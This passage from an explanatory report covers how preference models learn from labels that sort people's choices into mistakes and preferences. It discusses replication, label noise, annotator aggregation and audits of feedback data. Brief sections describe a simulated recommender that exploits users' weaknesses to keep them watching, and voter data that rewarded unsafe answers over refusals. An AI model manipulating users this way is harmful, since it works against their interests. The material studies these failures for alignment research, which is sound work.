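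Two cheaper checks need no new participants. One is to rerun a paper's own analysis. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes teams who did this for 64 recent articles in a leading journal. The teams fully reproduced the results of 58.2 per cent from the final dataset, but only 28.4 per cent from the raw data, because it was hard to reconstruct how the original researchers had cleaned the data and excluded cases. The other check is to give the data to a different analyst. OKO.press' *Czy naukowcy się mylą?* cites a study in which 74 per cent of such reanalyses reached the original conclusion.

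Running the experiments on a language model would be cheaper still. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, tried this with GPT-3.5 and 14 studies from Many Labs 2. They couldn't analyse six, including the calculator study, because the model gave almost identical answers to a key question across about 1,000 runs. The model matched the Many Labs 2 result in only three of the other eight. Newer models may do better, but the papers may be in their training data, in which case a match could come from memorisation.

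### When a real effect may not be a mistake

A replication can show that people behave as a paper claims, but not that they are wrong to do so. The figures below give each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. Park and colleagues list these figures alongside their own.

| Finding | Original d | Many Labs 2 d | Possible defence of the behaviour |
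|---|---|---|---|
| People expect others to choose as they would (traffic-ticket story) | 0.80 | 0.95 | One's own choice is some evidence about other people |
| A $45 scarf seems a more generous gift than a $55 coat | 0.69 | 0.78 | It is a fine scarf but a cheap coat |
| Students who haven't prepared expect the teacher to call on them | 0.39 | 0.18 | A nervous student may catch the teacher's eye |
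| The size of the odds matters less when the prize is a film star's kiss than when it is cash | 0.74 | −0.08 | None needed, as the effect did not appear |

The first finding has the name "false consensus", although part of it may be perfectly reasonable. Suppose someone has no idea how many drivers would pay a ticket rather than contest it, and considers every share from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. She then notices that she would pay. By Bayes' rule, her best estimate of the share who would pay becomes

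(1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 2/3

A driver who would contest the ticket should estimate one third by the same reasoning. The two estimates then differ by 33 percentage points, even though neither driver has made a mistake. The psychologist Robyn Dawes raised this objection in 1989. In 1994 Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement found that people still gave their own answer too much weight after learning what others had chosen, so part of the effect, but not all of it, does seem to be a real error. A coder who recorded the 0.95 as the size of the bias would overstate it.

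### The hot hand

In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky published a study of the "hot hand", the belief that a basketball player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again. Of 100 fans they surveyed, 91 held this belief. The researchers analysed professional games and had university players take about 100 shots each. They found no good evidence of hot streaks and concluded that fans were seeing patterns in random sequences. The belief became a standard textbook example of a bias.

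In 2018 Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo showed that the statistical test had a flaw, which appears with as few as three flips of a fair coin. To see it, you calculate, for each possible sequence, the share of heads among the flips that immediately follow a head.

| Sequence | Flips after a head | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | None | None |
| TTH | None | None |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
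| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

Two sequences have no flip after a head. The average for the other six is

(0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12

or about 42 per cent, even though the coin is fair. If we pool the flips instead, four of the eight that follow a head are heads, which is exactly half. The average is lower because every sequence counts equally. HHH contains two heads that follow a head, but it has no more weight than HTT, which contains a single tail.

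The same thing happens with shots. In 100 shots, a player who scores half the time and has no hot hand will on average score about 46 per cent of the time after three hits and 54 per cent after three misses. The 1985 test used a baseline of no difference, but the correct baseline was minus 8 points. The university players had done about 3 points better after three hits than after three misses. Miller and Sanjurjo's correction raised that difference to about 13 points, so data that had seemed to refute the hot hand now supported it.

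Suppose a player passes to a teammate who has just scored three times. A program trained on the literature in 2010 would have learned that the player wanted to win but was wrong to think the streak made his teammate more likely to score again. An assistant built on that program might have told him to ignore the streak. Coders and most psychologists would have agreed with the label. Repeating the study with new players and the same test would have repeated the test's flaw.

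Streaks are hard to measure in real games because defenders crowd a player who is scoring and he may attempt harder shots. Estimates from professional games range from no advantage to a small one. Fans may be right that the hot hand exists but wrong about its size. Those in the 1985 survey thought a 50 per cent shooter would score 61 per cent of the time after a hit and 42 per cent after a miss, which is probably far too large a gap. The label "mistake" might therefore be correct for their estimate of the effect's size but not for their belief that it exists.

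Expertise doesn't fully protect against errors like this. Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Preexisting Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, asked students and psychologists to evaluate invented studies. Graduate students and faculty were better than undergraduates at spotting weak experimental results, but psychological scientists were also more influenced by whether they already believed the hypothesis. A project that asks psychologists to review its labels should therefore include some who doubt the bias in question.

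### Which choices count as errors

The hot hand dispute is about facts, and better statistics can settle much of it. Psychologists also disagree about what counts as rational, which is harder to resolve with data. Kahneman and Tversky's school compares people's answers with the rules of logic, probability and consistent choice, and treats systematic departures as biases. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that these rules are often the wrong standard. In his view, a rule of thumb is rational if it works well in the environment where people use it.

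Gigerenzer's best-known disagreement with Tversky and Kahneman concerns Linda, whom they described in 1983 as an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination. About 85 per cent of people thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Gigerenzer objected that "probable" can also mean "plausible" in ordinary speech, and that people expect the description of Linda to matter. He also pointed to an experiment by Klaus Fiedler, in which the error rate fell from 91 to 22 per cent when people were asked how many of 100 people like Linda would fit each description.

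Kahneman and Tversky replied that they had reported a similar improvement in 1983, and that many biases remain when people think about frequencies. In 2001 Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer's, ran joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. The error appeared with some wordings and not others, and the two sides still disagreed about what this meant.

The choice of standard could change Dana's label even if both sides agreed on everything she did and thought. Suppose she refuses any job that would bring her home after six, without considering the salary. By the textbook rules, she has ignored relevant information. Gigerenzer might call her rule sensible, since nobody can predict what a promotion will be worth in ten years and the rule protects something she is sure about.

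According to an essay from Vanderbilt University's Robert Penn Warren Center, theorists of bounded rationality, the tradition to which Gigerenzer belongs, accept that some well-evidenced biases are real and harmful. Because both camps accept these biases, they are the safest ones to use as labels. A project still has to decide whose standard to apply, and it should record that decision as a normative assumption.

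### Whose behaviour the papers describe

Jeffrey Arnett examined six leading psychology journals in 2008 and found that 96 per cent of participants came from Western industrialised countries, which had about 12 per cent of the world's population. Many were students. In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan called such people WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and argued that they are often unusual.

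Labels based on studies of one culture can be wrong for people in another, as results from the ultimatum game show. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. American students usually offer close to half and often reject low offers. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, Henrich found that offers averaged 26 per cent and were almost always accepted. Under a simple economic model, rejecting free money is a mistake, but many psychologists attribute it to a preference for fairness. A program that learned from American studies that people want fair shares and will give up money to punish unfairness could misread a Machiguenga player who was happy with a quarter.

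Somewhat reassuringly, Many Labs 2 found that effects differed little between WEIRD and less WEIRD samples, so an effect that fails to replicate has often failed everywhere. But the project used short tasks that could run on a computer in many countries, so its results may not hold for decisions about careers or families. They also can't show whether people in different places would call the behaviour a mistake.

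### The risk in teaching a program about biases

A program that reads about biases also learns how to exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong illustrate this with a simulated system that chooses one of 1,000 videos each day for a user. Its only aim is to get her to watch to the end. Five numbers describe her tastes and another five describe her weakness for tricks such as cliff-hangers. The chance that she finishes a video is

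exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and her tastes, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and her weaknesses. Its value to her is 10 − 100Δ_R², where zero is the value of doing something else. The tricks keep her watching but do nothing for her.

Users finished about 77 per cent of the videos chosen by a system that had information on both their tastes and their weaknesses, and the average value to them was −2.4. When a system chose the video closest to their tastes, they finished 46 per cent, with an average value of about +3. Gorman and Armstrong also compared two systems that optimised only for being watched, one starting with information on users' tastes and the other with information on their weaknesses. The second did users more harm at first.

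The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that tricking people works as well as appealing to their tastes. Still, it concludes that it is safer for an AI to learn values directly than to learn biases and deduce the values, which counts against a library made up mostly of biases. Keeping the literature from a large language model is hardly practical, since its training data probably include much of it. But a project can make sure its labels record both what people wanted in each study and what they got wrong.

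### Admitting, weighting and updating claims

The following procedure applies these checks to a paper before it supplies any labels:

1. Separate the effect from the verdict. "People travel farther to save $5 on a cheap item" is an effect, and "this is a mistake" is a verdict.
2. Admit the effect if independent teams have repeated it and the combined estimate is clearly above zero. Keep untested findings in the collection, but don't train on them.
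3. Ask a statistician who had no part in the research to check the method as well as the result, since replications can share a flaw.
4. Write down the standard behind the verdict, such as consistency or the person's own later opinion. Admit "mistake" as a settled label only if critics of that standard also accept it, or if participants wanted to change their answers after hearing both sides.
5. Record who took part, and mark any use of the label for other populations as a guess.

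The weight of a label should reflect three doubts. Let e be the chance that the effect exists, a the chance that it explains this person's choice, and n the project's confidence that such a choice is a mistake. The weight for "this person made this mistake" is then

e × a × n

For status quo bias and Dana, a project might choose 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, which multiply to a weight of 0.27. Perfect evidence that the effect exists would replace the 0.9 with 1 and raise the weight only to 0.30. The remaining 0.73 includes the chance that Dana made some other mistake, so it isn't the probability that she chose well.

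The value of *a* should usually be modest. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of d = 0.18, as for the unprepared students, means that a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other group only about 55 per cent of the time. Even for the scarf effect, at d = 0.78, the figure is about 71 per cent. Any evidence about the individual, such as a sister's account of the search for a nursery, should normally count for more.

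Each label also needs a link to its paper, so that the project can find and remove it later. In 2012 a widely cited paper reported that people were more honest on forms they signed at the top instead of the bottom. The journal retracted it in 2021, after other researchers found that data in one of its experiments had been fabricated. A project that had used the paper would need to withdraw its labels, check any that relied on later papers citing it, and retrain the preference model. For disputed claims, the record should keep both positions with their dates, as in this entry for the hot hand:

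| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Effect | Most fans expect a player to score more often after several hits |
| Verdict in 1985 | Mistake, because shots showed no streaks |
| Challenge in 2018 | The test was biased against finding streaks |
| Present label | "Mistake" withdrawn for the belief that streaks exist; disputed for beliefs about their size |
| Population | American basketball fans |
| Action | Retrain any model that used the 1985 verdict |

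## Training a preference model on the labels

Training a preference model reproduces the mistakes in its labels along with everything else. For example, a model trained in 2010 on the literature about the hot hand would have fitted its labels very well, including their mistakes. The harm from such mistakes depends mainly on whether they are random or shared among judges.

### What random and shared errors do to the scores

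Suppose a great many people write about Dana, and coders label each text "home" or "promotion" according to which the author thinks she prefers. If p is the share of "home" labels, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of

r(home) − r(promotion) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Well-informed authors choose "home" in 80 per cent of cases, so the gap should be ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39. The table shows how two kinds of error affect it.

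| Labels | Share of "home" | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| All from well-informed authors | 80% | 1.39 |
| The same, with 10% of labels flipped at random | 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% | 1.05 |
| 45% from authors who assume that everyone wants promotion and choose "home" only 10% of the time | 0.55 × 80% + 0.45 × 10% = 48.5% | −0.06 |

Randomly flipping a fraction e of the labels multiplies the share's distance from 50 per cent by 1 − 2e, so the ranking can't reverse until more than half the labels are flipped. The shared assumption reverses the ranking once about 43 per cent of the authors hold it.

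Collecting more labels of the same kind makes the second problem worse. With 100 labels, the gap of −0.06 has a margin of error of about ±0.39, so it is clearly uncertain which job Dana prefers. With 10,000 labels, the margin falls to ±0.04, and the wrong ranking looks well established.

In experiments, training has tolerated substantial random error in the labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained preference models on partly random labels and tested them on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs for which the better answer is known. Accuracy was 80 per cent with a quarter of the labels corrupted, 76 per cent with half and 72 per cent with three quarters, and it fell to roughly chance only when every label was random. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise reversed a third of 300,000 simulated labels. The trend found with clean labels persisted, although in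 theory it takes more comparisons to appear. However, according to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), doubling the noise level in the Bradley-Terry formula halves every reward difference, so raters who used to get a pair right 90 per cent of the time get it right only 75 per cent of the time.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives a general formula for shared error. If a fraction f of the labels comes from people whose judgements have shifted by δ, the observed share is p + f·δ. For Dana, that is 0.80 + 0.45 × (−0.70) = 0.485. The paper focuses on the hypothesis that stressed or distressed raters might come to favour certain kinds of answer. It has no direct evidence that this has happened, but the formula applies to any shift.

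When raters' errors are correlated, each extra label adds less information, which widens the margin of error but doesn't move the average. For example, a thousand raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The term f·δ does move the average, even if every rater works alone.

Training a chatbot on the preference model's scores can enlarge a small shift in the labels. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength λ, that keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, a change of Δr in the gap between two answers' scores multiplies the odds of producing one over the other by exp(Δr/λ). If the share of labels favouring one answer moves from 50 to 53 per cent, the gap changes by 0.12. If λ is 0.1 (a value picked for illustration), the odds of producing that answer more than triple.

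### Majority votes, soft labels and separate models

The simplest way to combine several authors' labels is to train on the majority's choice. This handles occasional slips well but discards the vote count. If six authors choose "home" and four choose "promotion", the model receives the same label as if all ten had chosen "home", and training pushes the two options' scores as far apart as the other cases allow.

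A soft label uses the share of votes as the target, which preserves how the vote was split. For a vote of six to four, the target is 0.6 and the best-fitting gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. Training on each author's label separately leads to the same gap, but gives more weight to cases with more authors. Soft labels also limit the damage from a shared error. With 48.5 per cent for "home", a majority vote trains the model to predict that Dana wants the promotion, whereas a soft label trains it to rate the two jobs as almost level. That is still wrong, but an assistant trained on it would be less likely to push her towards the promotion.

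The gap is also hard to interpret, because the formula treats disagreement between authors as a weak preference in Dana. She might love her evenings even if only six in ten authors know it. A project that needs to represent both the authors' uncertainty and the strength of Dana's feelings should store them separately.

The practical difference between majority and soft labels can be small. *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares emotional support chatbots trained with majority labels, soft labels, and soft labels smoothed by its own method. People rated 100 responses on a five-point scale, and the average overall scores were 2.60 with majority labels, 2.57 with soft labels and 2.64 with smoothed labels. The chatbots are old, and each training example had only two to four expert labels, so the soft labels were very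 rough.

Training a separate model for each author or group avoids averaging their conflicting judgements. In the example, the well-informed authors would get a gap of 1.39 and the others ln(0.10 / 0.90) = −2.20, where pooling gave −0.06. In practice, the models usually share most of their parameters and have a small separate part for each author, so they can all learn from the same texts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Aida Davani and colleagues in which models that preserved individual perspectives could outperform majority labels on subjective tasks. They also cite jury learning, by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, in which the model's user chooses the people who make up the "jury" whose verdict it predicts.

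Choosing a jury makes sense when the question is whether a joke is offensive. In Dana's case, the two groups disagree about a fact, and their labels can't show which group is right. Dana's sister may only ever write about Dana, which is too little data to train a separate model, so the project would have to group her with other close relatives and hope they make similar mistakes.

### Estimating truth and reliability together

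If some authors are better judges than others, their votes should count for more. The difficulty is that a project needs the true labels to find the better judges, and needs the better judges to find the true labels. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates both at once. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips labelled for boredom, confusion and similar states, describes it in four steps:

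1. Use everyone's labels to estimate the most likely correct label for each item.
2. Treat those estimates as correct and work out each person's error rates.
3. Estimate the correct labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates are low enough or a set number of rounds is over.

The method gives each person a separate error rate for each true label, so it can allow for an author who recognises every mistake but often labels preferences as mistakes. In a simulation with three annotators per item, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that it recovered 88.7 per cent of the true labels, compared with 85.4 per cent for majority voting. When the annotators' errors depended on the true category, the figures were 88.1 and 79.4 per cent. *Help! Need Advice on Identifying Advice* (2020) applied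 the method to sentences from Reddit advice forums and also chose it over majority voting after checking against expert labels.

All this assumes, as Condorcet's jury theorem does, that people make their errors independently. *Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system for combining rough labels, guarantees that the error rate of a simple version of the method falls as workers are added, but only if the workers are independent and their average accuracy is above one half. Without independence, agreement is a poor guide to accuracy, and *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls the method "a popularity contest for labels".

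An invented example shows how a correct minority can be outvoted. Three ambitious colleagues and two relatives judge the same 100 cases in which someone refused a promotion. The relatives are always right. The colleagues are right except when the promotion came with a large pay rise, because they can't imagine turning one down.

| Refusals | Truth | Three colleagues | Two relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
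| 30 clear preferences | Preference | Preference | Preference |
| 30 clear mistakes | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |
| 40 refusals of a large pay rise | Preference | Mistake | Preference |

Suppose the first step uses a majority vote, which labels the 40 disputed cases "mistake". The second step compares everyone's judgements with these labels, so the colleagues appear to be right every time. The relatives appear to recognise all 30 preferences but only 30 of the 70 supposed mistakes, so their average accuracy across the two labels is 71 per cent. The third step therefore relies entirely on the colleagues' judgements and leaves the labels unchanged. In truth, the relatives' average accuracy is 100 per cent and the colleagues' is 71 per cent.

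The method could reach the right labels from a better starting point. If it began with the true labels, the second step would score the relatives as right every time, and the third would leave the labels unchanged. But nobody has the true labels at the start, and the wrong account fits the assumption of independent errors better than the right one does. Under that assumption, two relatives repeatedly making the same mistake is less of a coincidence than three colleagues doing so.

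Using the estimated reliabilities can also produce the wrong label in cases that a simple vote would get right. Suppose the colleagues' estimated accuracy is 95 per cent and the other estimates stay the same. On the next refusal, one colleague joins the relatives in saying "preference", so the vote is three to two for "preference", the correct label. The method still gives "mistake" a probability of about 94 per cent.

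*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs a case in which even knowing the annotators' correct error rates doesn't help. One annotator says no and the other two say yes. A calculation that assumes the annotators are independent gives yes a probability of 97 per cent. The real probability is 4 per cent, because the two who said yes hardly ever do so together, and this pattern of votes is 25 times more common when the answer is no.

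One method models which annotators tend to agree regardless of the truth. In a test with six language models as annotators, it raised accuracy from 82 to 90 per cent on relevance, from 72 to 79 on toxicity and from 61 to 68 on summaries, compared with a weighted vote that treats annotators as independent.

Allowing for shared errors among the colleagues and among the relatives prevents a program from counting the same opinion three times, but it can't always determine whose opinion is right. Two explanations then fit the 100 refusals equally well. Either the colleagues share a prejudice about pay, or the relatives share a habit of making excuses for people.

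Cai and Li (2025) face a similar ambiguity in *Users as Annotators* when they try to estimate how attentively chatbot users choose between two answers. A fully attentive user who prefers model A's answers 60 per cent of the time produces the same pattern of choices as a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 who would choose A every time if fully attentive. Cai and Li need outside information to tell the two apart, and suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples.

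*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) also recommends outside information for language models that act as judges. It found that ten such models provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies were each over 90 per cent accurate, yet all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A project that uses several language models as coders should therefore not count their agreement as several independent opinions.

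Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to measure accuracy, find shared mistakes and choose a voting rule. None of the fixed rules they tried was best for every pattern of error. When they applied their selection procedure to eight outside datasets on factual accuracy, it selected a plain majority vote every time, so using a more elaborate rule should require evidence that it works better.

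### Giving disputed labels less weight

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, build Dawid and Skene's method into the training of chatbots. They assume that each comparison between two answers has one true preference, which nobody observes directly. They describe this preference as a statistical summary of varied opinions, not the only correct answer, but their calculation still treats every departure from it as an error.

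That assumption is doubtful for chatbot answers, since one person may like a joke that another finds irritating. It fits Dana's case better, because the authors are all trying to describe the same woman's wishes, but the assumption that errors are independent fits her case much worse.

The procedure estimates how often each annotator says "A is better", "B is better" or "tie" for each possible true preference. It uses these rates to choose the most likely preference for each comparison, and drops any comparison where that is a tie. It gives each remaining comparison a weight based on how much the reliable annotators agree. With equally reliable annotators and the standard setting, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two vote gets 0.51. The weight never falls below one half, so disputed comparisons still have considerable influence.

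Huang and colleagues tested this on two datasets, with two language models and three training methods that learn from comparisons without a separate preference model. They measured how often the trained chatbots' answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model on standard benchmarks. Results were better than with ordinary training in 32 of 36 comparisons, and the improvement was statistically significant in 15. For one typical pairing, the win rate adjusted for answer length rose from 35.6 to 38.3 per cent. It would have been 35.8 per cent without the reliability estimates, so most of the gain came from those estimates rather than the weights.

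The largest gains can be misleading. On one dataset, a training method called SimPO cut a model's win rate on a set of hard questions from 36.9 to 6.1 per cent. The new procedure raised it to 26.1 per cent, so the model still did worse than it had before any of this training.

The procedure also raised the share of comparisons classed as ties from about 12 per cent to 29 per cent in one dataset and 32 per cent in the other. Huang and colleagues see this as removing ambiguous examples, but when the labels are about people, it carries the same risk as discarding disputed cases.

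They also found that annotators with very low reliability scores had mostly labelled only a few comparisons, too few for a stable estimate. In a project about Dana, an annotator who knows Dana well and judges nobody else would have the same problem. The project should set that annotator's weight from the record of how they know Dana, since the procedure has almost no other information about them.

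### Training on the reasons as well

The training described so far uses only the verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that Bradley-Terry training doesn't capture which qualities decided a comparison or how much each one mattered, so several explanations fit the same label, as with the student who chose Brown.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test set from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compare two chatbot answers and explain their choice in writing. GPT-5 broke each explanation into atomic claims, short statements that each make a single point. It kept only claims about something specific in the answers, merged duplicates, and dropped claims that conflicted with one another. The final set has 1,000 comparisons with three to seven claims each.

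A model under test lists its five main reasons before giving its verdict. Another language model matches each reason with at most one human claim and scores every match from 0 to 1. The tested model's rationale consistency is its total score divided by the number of human claims, averaged over all comparisons. Matching each reason at most once stops a model from scoring well with one broad reason that fits every claim.

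One comparison involved advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred answer B and made four claims, including that answer A left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. Three of o3's reasons matched the experts' claims, but none of o3-mini's did. It favoured B for using emoji and for describing its advertisements as under 100 characters, without checking their length.

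Across the whole test, o3 and o3-mini chose the experts' preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50 per cent lower. Even the best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. The paper uses "deceptive alignment" to describe right verdicts with wrong reasons, but the term usually refers to an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims. These results can be explained without pretence, because a model can learn a shortcut that usually works.

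Wang and colleagues then trained models that write out their reasons before judging. They rewarded one version only for the correct verdict. For the other, they multiplied that reward by a score for matching the human reasons, which was higher when the matching reasons came first.

| Measure | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests subtle differences between answers | 84.9% | 87.1% |
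| Accuracy on JudgeBench, which tests harder reasoning | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Chatbot's score in creative writing after training with the model | 62.0% | 69.1% |
| Chatbot's score on hard prompts after training with the model | 19.1% | 21.2% |

These figures are for the larger of the two models. The margins of error overlap for hard prompts but not for creative writing. Training on verdicts alone also made the reasons worse, lowering rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while training on both verdicts and reasons raised it to 0.37. On a separate set of creative writing, it rose only from 0.24 to 0.25, so the improvement hardly carried over to a new subject. Rewarding the reasons without the verdict failed because the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

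Rationale consistency treats human reasons as the correct answers, but those reasons may be wrong. The choice blindness experiments showed that people will defend a choice they never made. Removing vague and conflicting claims doesn't show that the remaining claims explain anyone's choice, so a model could score perfectly by learning the reasons that people find respectable.

The reply is weaker for the advertisements than for Dana. Anyone can count an advertisement's characters, so the character count is a good reason whether or not it influenced the expert. There is no similar way to check an author's statement that Dana was afraid. A project could reward a model only for reproducing reasons that someone has checked, such as the nursery's fees, and leave the rest for reviewers to read.

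Reasons have another use, even when they are incomplete. In the first example, 45 per cent of the authors assumed that everyone wants promotion. Counting votes can't distinguish them from authors who know Dana, but reading their texts might. An author who writes "nobody turns down money like that" has expressed a general belief without showing any knowledge of her, and a coder can record that before anyone decides how much weight to give the verdict.

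### Choosing an option

The project should choose how to train the preference model based on the causes of disagreement between judges found in the reliability and bias checks.

| Cause of the disagreement | Suitable option | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional slips, made independently | Majority vote, or Dawid and Skene if each author has judged many cases | Authors with few cases get unstable reliability scores |
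| Too little information about the subject | Soft labels | The model takes the authors' doubt for a weak preference |
| Different tastes or standards | A separate model for each group | Somebody has to choose whose standard to apply |
| An assumption that many authors share | Trusted cases and written reasons, used to decide whose labels to discount | Few cases have an answer worth trusting |
| Agreement on the verdict for different reasons | Training on checked reasons as well as verdicts | The model learns respectable excuses |

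A project will often face several of these at once. It can set aside perhaps 100 cases in which the subject's own account, later choices and known circumstances all support the same label, then test which option recovers those labels best. With 100 cases, an accuracy of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about eight points. That is precise enough to detect a method that always matches the ambitious colleagues' judgements on large pay rises, but not to separate two methods that differ by a point or two, so in that case the project may as well use the simpler one.

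## Testing the trained model beyond its labels

Developers usually set some labels aside during training and count how many of them the finished model predicts. This catches a model that has memorised its training texts, but the same people wrote the held-out labels, which contain the same errors. Suppose a project holds out the labels of 200 refused promotions. In 80 of them the job came with a large pay rise, and the labellers wrongly called all 80 refusals mistakes because they couldn't imagine turning down the money. The other 120 labels are correct. A model that repeats their error would score 100 per cent, while a model that was right about all 200 people would score 60 per cent and the project would reject it.

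A small set of trusted cases can reveal some of these errors. The tests below target others, and most don't require a known right answer for each case.

### Auditing what the labels reward

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, list the qualities that win votes in a set of comparisons between chatbot answers. Nobody has to guess in advance what those qualities might be. The method has four steps:

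1. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracts one answer's list from the other's.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild each difference from a menu of 32 features, using about four at a time. This limit pushes it towards features that each capture one recognisable contrast.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the contrast in words, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results correlate with the feature's values.
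4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning.

The regression has the same shape as Bradley-Terry, with a weighted sum in place of the gap between scores:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βz + γℓ)))

Here z is how much stronger the feature is in A than in B, ℓ is the difference in length, and β is the weight the researchers want to estimate. Including ℓ stops a feature from getting credit just because longer answers tend to win.

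The first three steps don't use the votes, so researchers can run them before paying for any judgements. They show which preferences the data could measure. If every promotion in a collection comes with both more money and longer hours, a model can't learn which of these people care about, however many labels it is trained on.

Across seven datasets, the features achieved on average 67 per cent of a full preference model's improvement over guessing. They kept 84 per cent of the improvement available from the lists of numbers they summarise. In one dataset, some annotators had explained their choices. At least one of the four active features matched the explanation in 60.4 per cent of 5,000 comparisons, against 33.3 per cent for four inactive features picked at random. The features therefore resemble the reasons people give, though we can't assume, after the choice blindness experiments, that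 people chose for those reasons.

On LMArena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the comparisons and found many in which one chatbot had rightly refused a toxic request and the voter had chosen the other's unsafe answer. A preference model trained on the votes picked the safe answer in only 8.9 per cent of safety tests, where guessing would give 25 per cent. After the researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 comparisons in which the refusal feature was strongest, the figure rose to 46.2 per cent, with no clear loss on other skills.

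Another result shows why someone has to read the examples as well as the list. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability cut an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. They seem to have disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to what they had asked. A model could still learn that sustainability is bad in general and mark down an answer to someone who cares about it.

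Preferences also reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it with the paid annotators of another dataset, so a project that pools sources may train on contradictory labels.

The audit misses a third of what a full model picks up. The researchers also left out questions with a correct answer, because lists of this kind probably don't record whether an answer is true. Whether the local nursery was full is a question of that kind. Reversing labels also requires somebody to decide which preferences are unwanted. Few people would object to that decision for toxic requests, but a manager could use the same tool to remove every sign that people like short hours. The project should record each reversal as a normative assumption, along with who made it.

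### Changing the wording and the facts separately

A model that reads texts about people may respond to how an author writes as well as to what the author reports. To test for this, a project can write each case four ways, pairing each of two sets of facts with each of two tones. The swap tests described earlier instead changed a detail about the subject to see whether authors reacted.

In one version, Dana wanted the promotion and turned it down after a sleepless night worrying that she would fail. In the other, she had done the job for six months as a stand-in and disliked it. The plain wording says "Dana said no." The scornful wording says "Typical Dana, she said no", which adds contempt without adding a claim about what she wanted. Suppose the model gives these chances that refusing was a mistake by her own lights:

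| | Plain | Scornful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted the job, afraid of failing | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Had tried the job and disliked it | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.525 | 0.775 | 0.65 |

Changing the facts moves the average score by 0.40, so the model uses them. But changing the tone moves it by 0.25, and a sneering tone is enough to make the model rate a well-informed refusal as a probable mistake. A project would run this test on a hundred or more cases and count how often tone alone reverses the verdict. It needs to vary both facts and tone, because a model that scored every text 0.65 would pass the tone test while ignoring the facts.

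Two people who haven't seen the model's scores should check that each pair of wordings makes the same claims. A test of Delphi, a model built to give moral judgements, shows why this is difficult. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of them, most often when they concerned poor or homeless people. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", it disagreed with only 0.2 per cent.

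The one word that seems to cause this failure also changes the claim. Someone who denies that poor people have a right may be describing an unjust country rather than approving of it. Jiang and colleagues interpret the difference similarly, as a gap between how the world is and how people think it ought to be.

They also tested Delphi on 259 situations with added circumstances. Delphi labels killing a bear "wrong", killing one to save a child "okay", and killing one to please a child "wrong". Its verdicts always moved in the same direction as people's, and the size of the change also matched in 74.5 per cent of cases.

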